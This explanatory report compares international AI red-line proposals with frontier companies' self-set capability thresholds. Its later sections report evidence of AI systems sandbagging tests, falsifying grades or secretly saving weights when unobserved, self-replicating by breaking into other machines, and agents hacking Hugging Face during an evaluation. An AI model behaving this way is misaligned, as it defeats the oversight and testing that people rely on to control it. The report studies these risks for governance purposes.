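# International red lines for AI as an alternative to company-set thresholds

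## What are AI red lines, and who has called for them?

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a ban on something an AI system does, or on something people do with one, that holds whatever the benefits of crossing it. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked governments to agree on a list of such bans. Two appeals have drawn most of the attention. Chinese and Western researchers signed the first, a statement, in Beijing in March 2024. Three research and advocacy groups launched the second, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, and it set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement. Both appeals came while the companies building the most capable systems were writing their own safety limits.

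### Limits that companies set for themselves

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A rule for frontier models therefore applies to whichever models are currently the most capable, rather than to all models above a fixed level of ability.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, delay release or stop. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger filters and better protection against theft before anyone outside the company can use it. Companies publish their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches them, in policies called safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

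At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which these risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close its models were to those thresholds, and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

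That last promise is stronger than one might expect of a voluntary pledge, but the company applies it itself. The company sets the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. It may revise its whole approach if it tells the public why. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check that it keeps to its own framework. A self-set threshold is one that a company writes, interprets and can change in this way.

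At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If fully developed, these would set a minimum threshold for every developer, with a shared way of measuring it.

### Use red lines and behaviour red lines

A post on the OECD's AI policy blog, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives the fullest definition of the term. It was written in support of the Global Call, so it is also a fair guide to what the campaigners mean. It defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" of two kinds. Use red lines limit what people may do with AI, while behaviour red lines limit what an AI system itself may do or be able to do. In practice, the duty to comply with a behaviour red line falls on whoever builds the system.

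A use red line on surveillance would forbid a police force from running AI-based mass surveillance in public places, even if its system were capable of it. A behaviour red line would require the developer to build a system that cannot be persuaded to spy on people. For example, an AI agent whose owner asks for help with home security would still have to refuse to track the neighbours. The blog argues for behaviour red lines because fines and prison sentences come after the harm, which is little use if the harm is an irreversible loss of human control. It concludes that developers should have to show in advance that their systems will not cross the line.

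In principle, a red line differs from a capability threshold because a company can proceed with a model that passes a threshold if its safeguards are good enough, whereas no safeguards make it acceptable to cross a red line. The difference narrows in practice. To apply a ban on any system "able to" do something dangerous, someone must decide how much ability counts, and that decision sets a capability threshold. A behaviour red line then differs from the companies' thresholds mostly in who sets the level and whether anyone can waive it.

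### The Beijing statement

The Beijing statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the series in October 2023 with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, the participants already asked for "clear red lines". The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley included their statement in its release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants proposed immediately terminating any system that crossed a line, along with every copy of it, but did not yet name any lines.

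They did so on 10 and 11 March 2024 in Beijing, at the second dialogue hosted by the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI. Concordia AI counted 24 signatories in its newsletter on Chinese AI policy, *AI Safety in China #13*. They included Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean with influence in Chinese policy circles. Several signatories came from industry, including Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. Concordia AI found those two signatures notable because neither man had expressed major concern about frontier risks before, but added that the statement does not commit their companies to anything.

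On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' own account of a private meeting, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit them to a policy.

The list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

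1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should have the ability to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as much as making an exact copy.
2. Power seeking. No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
3. Assisting weapon development. No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
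4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross one of the other four lines.

Some of these red lines are narrower than their headings suggest. The deception line does not cover ordinary lies to users. It is meant to protect the other lines, since a regulator can hardly enforce a limit on a system that hides how close it is to that limit. The cyberattack line excludes attacks that a person directs with AI help. The self-improvement line, however, is very broad. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so a laboratory that told an AI system to build its own successor but gave it no help would cross the line.

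All five red lines concern what systems do or can do. The list omits uses such as nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the signatories called it non-exhaustive and meant to extend it. The red lines depend heavily on words like "unduly" and "substantially", which the scientists did not quantify. Whether anyone can test for these behaviors and capabilities is a separate problem.

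The statement also has an enforcement plan, which gets less attention than the list but is in some ways bolder. Governments would start by registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that they could see the most advanced systems inside their borders and stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met the shared standard, so a developer that moved to a lenient country would lose its customers abroad.

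Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The scientists also called on developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety, a figure they had already used at Ditchley. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, had signed both statements, but Concordia AI pointed out that he suggested 10 or 15 percent in a discussion published later that month.

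### Venice, Shanghai and London

At the Venice dialogue in September 2024, the scientists considered how to tell when a system was nearing a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or deployment. The scientists presented this as a way to build on and harmonise the companies' voluntary policies, so they were already treating red lines and company thresholds as parts of one scheme.

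The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was about deception. Its signatories held that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) observed. The signatories asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions AI must never take. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' summary of the series, adds that they wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

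The London statement of April 2026, whose English text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), drops the term "red lines". It deals with criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories wanted governments and developers to jointly set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and a possibly temporary delay in release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

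This request is more modest than the one from Beijing. In 2024 the scientists wanted no system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, several of the same people wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and they asked for identity checks on users and early access for defenders. Once the capability exists, a legally binding common floor may be all that is left to ask for.

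### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), CHAI and The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, organised the call. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as supporters, including nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website now lists more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations, including eleven former heads of state or ministers.

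People from the leading developers signed too. The release named OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and the website also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They signed as individuals, and none of their three employers is on the list of organisations. That list does include one frontier developer, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

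In a text only a few sentences long, the campaign asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its explanation of next steps is much milder. There, the outcome for the end of 2026 is either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement in which willing states launch talks on a treaty. Either of those would open a negotiation, whereas the main demand is for a finished agreement with enforcement. Whether the campaign met its deadline therefore depends on which of these goals it is judged against.

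As for which lines, the campaign offers examples. Its use red lines would prohibit:

- handing nuclear launch authority to AI
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pass themselves off as human
- AI-generated child sexual abuse material and manipulative contact with minors
- superhuman persuasion aimed at whole populations.

Its behaviour red lines cover weapons of mass destruction, the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit any system that people could not immediately switch off if they lost control of it.

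The examples clearly overlap with the Beijing red lines, but the wording differs. The self-replication example requires human authorisation but no longer requires human assistance, so a laboratory could approve an AI-built successor without helping to build it. Power seeking and deception of regulators are no longer included. The cyber example is listed under behaviours, but it forbids uncontrolled release, which is something a developer does. A controlled release would presumably be allowed.

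The campaign does not endorse these lines or any others, so it would be a mistake to rely on them too heavily. It leaves scientists and diplomats to define the lines in later talks. That must have made it easier to gather signatures, since people who care only about nuclear command and people who care only about children's safety can both sign. The signatures show that three hundred prominent people want red lines, but not how many of them would accept a particular one.

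The campaign says a treaty would have three parts: a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation. National governments would write the prohibitions into domestic law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An international technical body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance across companies and countries.

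### How far the calls depart from company thresholds

The Global Call presents international red lines as an extension of company thresholds, although supporters and critics alike tend to treat the two as rivals. Its red lines are meant to "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments", so that every provider of advanced AI is accountable to shared thresholds. In its explanatory notes, the campaign says that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already begun to put behaviour red lines into practice. Its example is OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The campaign wants the companies' definitions to be harmonised and strengthened.

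For behaviour red lines, the proposal is close to a common minimum standard backed by a treaty. Its content could come largely from the companies, but someone else would have the power to interpret and relax it. That would still be a large change, because companies can now rewrite their own frameworks.

A company's capability thresholds don't cover red lines on use, such as a ban on governments giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons. A company can refuse to sell, and the campaign cites Anthropic, which in early 2026 refused to lift two limits in a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, one on fully autonomous weapons and the other on domestic mass surveillance. But such a refusal binds only one supplier, and the customer can look for another. An agreement between states would bind the governments themselves, which no company's safety framework can do.

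### Six domains or seven

In the six months after the launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The campaign takes this as a sign that views on what is unacceptable may be converging.

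One of the six has a detailed published record. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) sets out the results. Its seven domains cover all six in the campaign's summary, with manipulation and children's safety combined into one, and add two more: autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice, which includes AI-decided criminal sentences and political surveillance. The report includes a disclaimer that its red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants" and are ideas that gathered notable support.

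It is doubtful that the experts agreed independently. The Future Society co-organised the Global Call, convened the London session as a follow-up to it, and then analysed the transcripts, so the experts were invited to discuss red lines by people campaigning for them. The campaign's published examples are not separate evidence either, since the one on children's safety repeats the London recommendation on child-rights impact assessments in nearly the same words. The workshops show that people willing to attend such a meeting name similar dangers, but they are weak evidence about the views of officials or companies that stayed away.

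Groups that agreed on the domains could still disagree about the specific red lines. On loss of control, the London participants discussed much more specific measures than Beijing's ban on power seeking, such as outright bans on systems that update their own weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour) in real time, and on giving advanced models access to large financial or cloud-computing services. On CBRN weapons, several of them wanted courts to extend the existing weapons conventions to AI instead of having a new treaty, which might turn out weaker.

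Participants shared that caution throughout the session. They broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty, and that it was more workable to put red-line safeguards into procurement rules, financing arrangements, sector regulation and model laws that each country could adapt. They thought regulators could act sooner on frontier companies, beginning by measuring whether each company follows its published safety framework.

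## Why do proponents think companies' own thresholds are not enough?

Measuring whether a company follows its safety framework only helps if the framework commits the company to something. Campaigners for red lines doubt that it does, for four reasons:

1. A company can move its own threshold.
2. It judges for itself whether a model has crossed one.
3. It pays no penalty for ignoring the result.
4. Competition pushes it towards the standard of its least careful rival.

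These claims call for different remedies. For example, an auditor could correct a company's misjudgement of its own model but have no power to stop the company from rewriting its policy a month later.

Most of the arguments come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). One of its authors works at CeSIA, which helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The paper points to a threshold that Anthropic dropped. It also objects that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that a company with a weak threshold puts pressure on the others to match it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about companies "checking their own homework". The Global Call demands "severe penalties".

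Proponents argue that the companies' promises are too weak to rely on, a claim readers can check against the companies' frameworks. None of them holds that only external, verifiable lines can constrain a company. The Global Call would build on voluntary commitments, and Anterola and colleagues would let any company set stricter thresholds than the common floor.

### Moving the threshold

Anthropic's policy changes are the easiest to check because the company publishes a log of them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

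Some of the changes affected thresholds that overlap with proposed red lines. The original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication that triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, after thirteen months, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not need the stronger safeguards. Seven months before that change, the Beijing signatories had put autonomous replication first on their list of red lines. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but a red line is supposed to hold even when the developer changes its mind.

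Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

The biggest change, made in version 3.0 in February 2026, concerns pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. These commitments did not depend on what rivals did.

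Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the same level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. So if Anthropic has no clear lead and even one of those competitors can't make that argument, neither promise applies.

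Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Under the company's July 2026 revision of that threshold, a dramatic speed-up from AI tools does not count by itself if the overall pace of AI progress is constant or slowing. Revising the threshold therefore also affects when the company has to delay.

Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The chief executive and a designated member of staff make the final decision, but the board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. This is a serious internal process, but Anthropic's commitment in these cases is much weaker than a promise to pause.

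### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Cyberattacks are a good test of how far the frameworks agree, since all three leading Western developers evaluate their models for hacking ability. The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Company and framework | Level | What a model must do to reach it |
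|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Deferred | Anthropic described the danger but left the threshold and safeguards undecided |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | None | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | One level | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
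| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal |

OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on how much harm the model would add. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues still think these two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum is feasible at that level. They find no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies.

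Unlike the other companies, Anthropic has no policy that requires it to add safeguards in response to any cyber test result, though it still tests for cyber capabilities. Version 2.2 of its policy deferred setting a cyber threshold, which at least implied that one would follow.

The gaps extend beyond these three. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It found that nine of twelve published policies included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development.

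### Judging one's own models

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI was already dealing with an accident, not involving Astra, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation.

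For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

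On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model broadly on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

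This is evidence that self-set thresholds can have an effect, although the break-in makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from the threshold. But OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what was good enough. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters behind the model's own refusals, so the safeguards can't be judged by that figure alone, and the company itself decided that together they were sufficient. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the framework set no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

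OpenAI had also promised to halt development of a Critical model, but it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules, while other Astra work continued.

Outside audits could check companies' judgements of themselves without a treaty, but their main weakness is auditors' limited access to company information. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

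In a recent audit, METR had unusually deep access to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October 2026. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore cannot check the reasoning themselves and have to trust METR, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

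In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The company could still ask these evaluators to leave, so a legal right of access would make this remedy much stronger.

### The price of a broken promise

When companies made their promises in Seoul, breaking them carried no legal penalty. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are now beginning to give company frameworks legal force. According to Anterola and colleagues, the two state laws require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

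As signed in September 2025, SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. The EU AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It is therefore no longer generally true that companies face no penalty, although a small fine may not change much.

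The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 still let companies write some of their own rules. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that both laws largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, calls for "state of the art" methods without specifying them, so a company can still pick a method that suits it.

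A company can also separate its legal duties from its wider promises. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. This is a sensible way to deal with several legal systems, but a regulator may be enforcing a narrower document than the one the public has read.

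A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. A legislature could avoid this by writing the thresholds itself and appointing someone to test models against them. This would address the problems of companies moving their thresholds, judging their own compliance and facing no penalties, for every developer the legislature can regulate, without any international agreement.

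### Pressure from rivals

The companies themselves make the argument about competition. Anthropic attributes its 2026 rewrite to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not happened yet. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind writes that its framework will reduce risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

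OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this provision to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the safeguards it requires would depend partly on those of the least careful developer.

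This example uses invented numbers to show why good intentions may not be enough. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to keep a strict threshold or relax it. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A relaxes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by relaxing and 3 by holding. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by holding. A gains one point by relaxing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both relax and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held.

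A penalty changes the choice only if its size times the chance of detection exceeds 1, the gain from relaxing a threshold. With a penalty of 5 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.5, so a company still does better by relaxing. If the chance rises to three in ten, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both companies do better by keeping their thresholds. This is why campaigners ask for verification and penalties together. It also suggests that a $1 million fine would do little if releasing a frontier model a few weeks early were worth far more.

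The example assumes that companies gain nothing by holding back, which is probably too pessimistic. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Neither the law nor Anthropic's own policy, which by then had no cyber threshold, required this restriction.

So companies do sometimes give up an advantage voluntarily. But Anthropic's restraint depended on its managers' judgement at the time, and on 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. It is hard to know whether the company would have waited that long if a less careful rival had been about to release something similar.

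### Limits agreed between companies

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also each keep to their own thresholds as long as the others do. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works roughly like this. But each company has to see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to tell whether the promise applies.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). He had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

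Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a short comment with the same title, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

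That seems too harsh, since the proposal came with a candidate measure. Pachocki suggests perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan wants these problems fixed before loss becomes the basis for a limit.

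It is progress when rival companies exchange such data, because each must see what the other is doing to react to it. But a promise between labs does not change the payoffs in the example, so each could still gain by relaxing first. A developer that never joined would also have no obligation.

A national law could bind every developer that operates or sells in the country, so it could also remove the pressure between domestic rivals. It has much less power over a foreign developer that trains and uses its models at home. Suppose only A's government imposes an effective penalty. A then keeps to its threshold while B relaxes its own, which leaves A with a payoff of 1 and B with 4. A would have been better off if both had relaxed, so its government has a reason not to act alone.

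The case for an international rule is strongest where it would prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic's policy comes close to making this case. It recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid such a race. The Global Call warns that developers might move to countries with laxer rules, so an international rule would have to cover those countries as well as the ones where frontier developers now work.

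## Can a red line be defined and checked?

A ban that binds rival countries needs wording that inspectors from each country would apply the same way. Stuart Russell, one of the conveners of the Beijing dialogue, and other members of a World Economic Forum council proposed three criteria in the Forum's *AI red lines*. The prohibited behaviour should be clear and measurable, the harm should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the ban should apply in all places and contexts. They conceded that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction falls short on clarity, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends.

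The main problem with the Beijing lines is also a lack of clarity. Few people would defend the outcomes they describe, but it is often hard to say what evidence would show that a system had crossed one.

### What would count as a breach

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception ban the ability itself, since they state that no system "should be able to" do these things. One successful test therefore shows a breach, even if the system has never done the thing outside a laboratory. A failed test proves much less, because another team might succeed with better tools or more attempts. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that it is not yet feasible to put an upper bound on what a model can do, so a regulator cannot prove that a system complies with these lines. The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who face the same difficulty.

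The power-seeking line bans actions, so the evidence would have to come from records of what a system did. Someone would then have to decide whether the system had gained power "unduly". An agent that rents extra servers to finish a job has gained some power, and whether that is acceptable depends on what its owner allowed.

The weapons line bans substantially increasing people's ability to design such weapons. To measure an increase, researchers have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't, on a harmless stand-in task. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete the task without the model and 15 in 100 complete it with the model. Someone must still decide whether ten extra successes per 100 people are "substantial".

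The red line on deception protects the others because a test cannot rule out a dangerous ability in a model that can mislead its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). A test that reveals a dangerous ability is valid even if the model was trying to hide it, but a failure shows that the ability is missing only if testers have reason to think the model was trying to do well.

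There is some evidence that models can deceive in this way. Fortune (2026) reported on experiments led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song in which models graded other models. In some cases a model appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, but falsified scores or secretly saved the other model's weights to a different server when it thought they weren't. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assessed the quality of evidence in 19 studies and rated strategic deception "weakly plausible". That rating describes the evidence, which came mostly from artificial settings, not the likelihood of deception.

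The best evidence of a breach would come from experiments in which testers already know what a model can do and check whether it hides those abilities.

### Has AI crossed the replication line?

Researchers have tested autonomous replication more directly than most of the other lines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to a command line and a program that made it plan in steps, then told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

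This was an easy version of the task because the model's files were already in its working folder, and it did not have to find a new computer or get past any security. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, and found that 11 could copy themselves. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

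The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the steps of self-replication separately. It measures whether a model can obtain resources, extract model weights, set up a copy on new hardware and keep it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. But RepliBench never required a model to complete the whole sequence.

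Uuk and colleagues counted the Fudan follow-up as evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as evidence against it, so they rated the overall case "speculative". Their search covered studies only up to August 2025, and newer results have made that rating out of date.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a second machine and copy themselves to it. Earlier replication tests had left out the break-in. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs, not counting runs in which it refused. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

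Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 81 percent, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. However, Claude had no access to its own weights, so the researchers had it install a copy of another Qwen model, which is not self-replication. The Beijing line covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but that Qwen model is probably weaker than Claude, since it scored only 19 percent on the same task.

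The wording of a red line also affects how to count refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. A refusal does not show that a model is unable to do something, so a test for a banned ability should leave refusals out, which gives a success rate of 33 percent. A test for banned behaviour should include them, which lowers the rate to 15 percent.

Conditions in the experiment were still much easier than on the open internet. The prompt named each target, and each target had one simple flaw, no defences and the right kind of chips. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside test conditions.

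### Approval and assistance

It is less clear whether any of these systems copied itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", because the phrase is ambiguous. It may describe an ability, meaning that the system can copy itself without people's help, or conduct, meaning that it did so without anyone's permission.

| Experiment | Did people ask for a copy? | What people provided | Result |
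|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Tools, files and the machine | 5 and 9 successes in 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025, main test | Yes | Tools and a target machine | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
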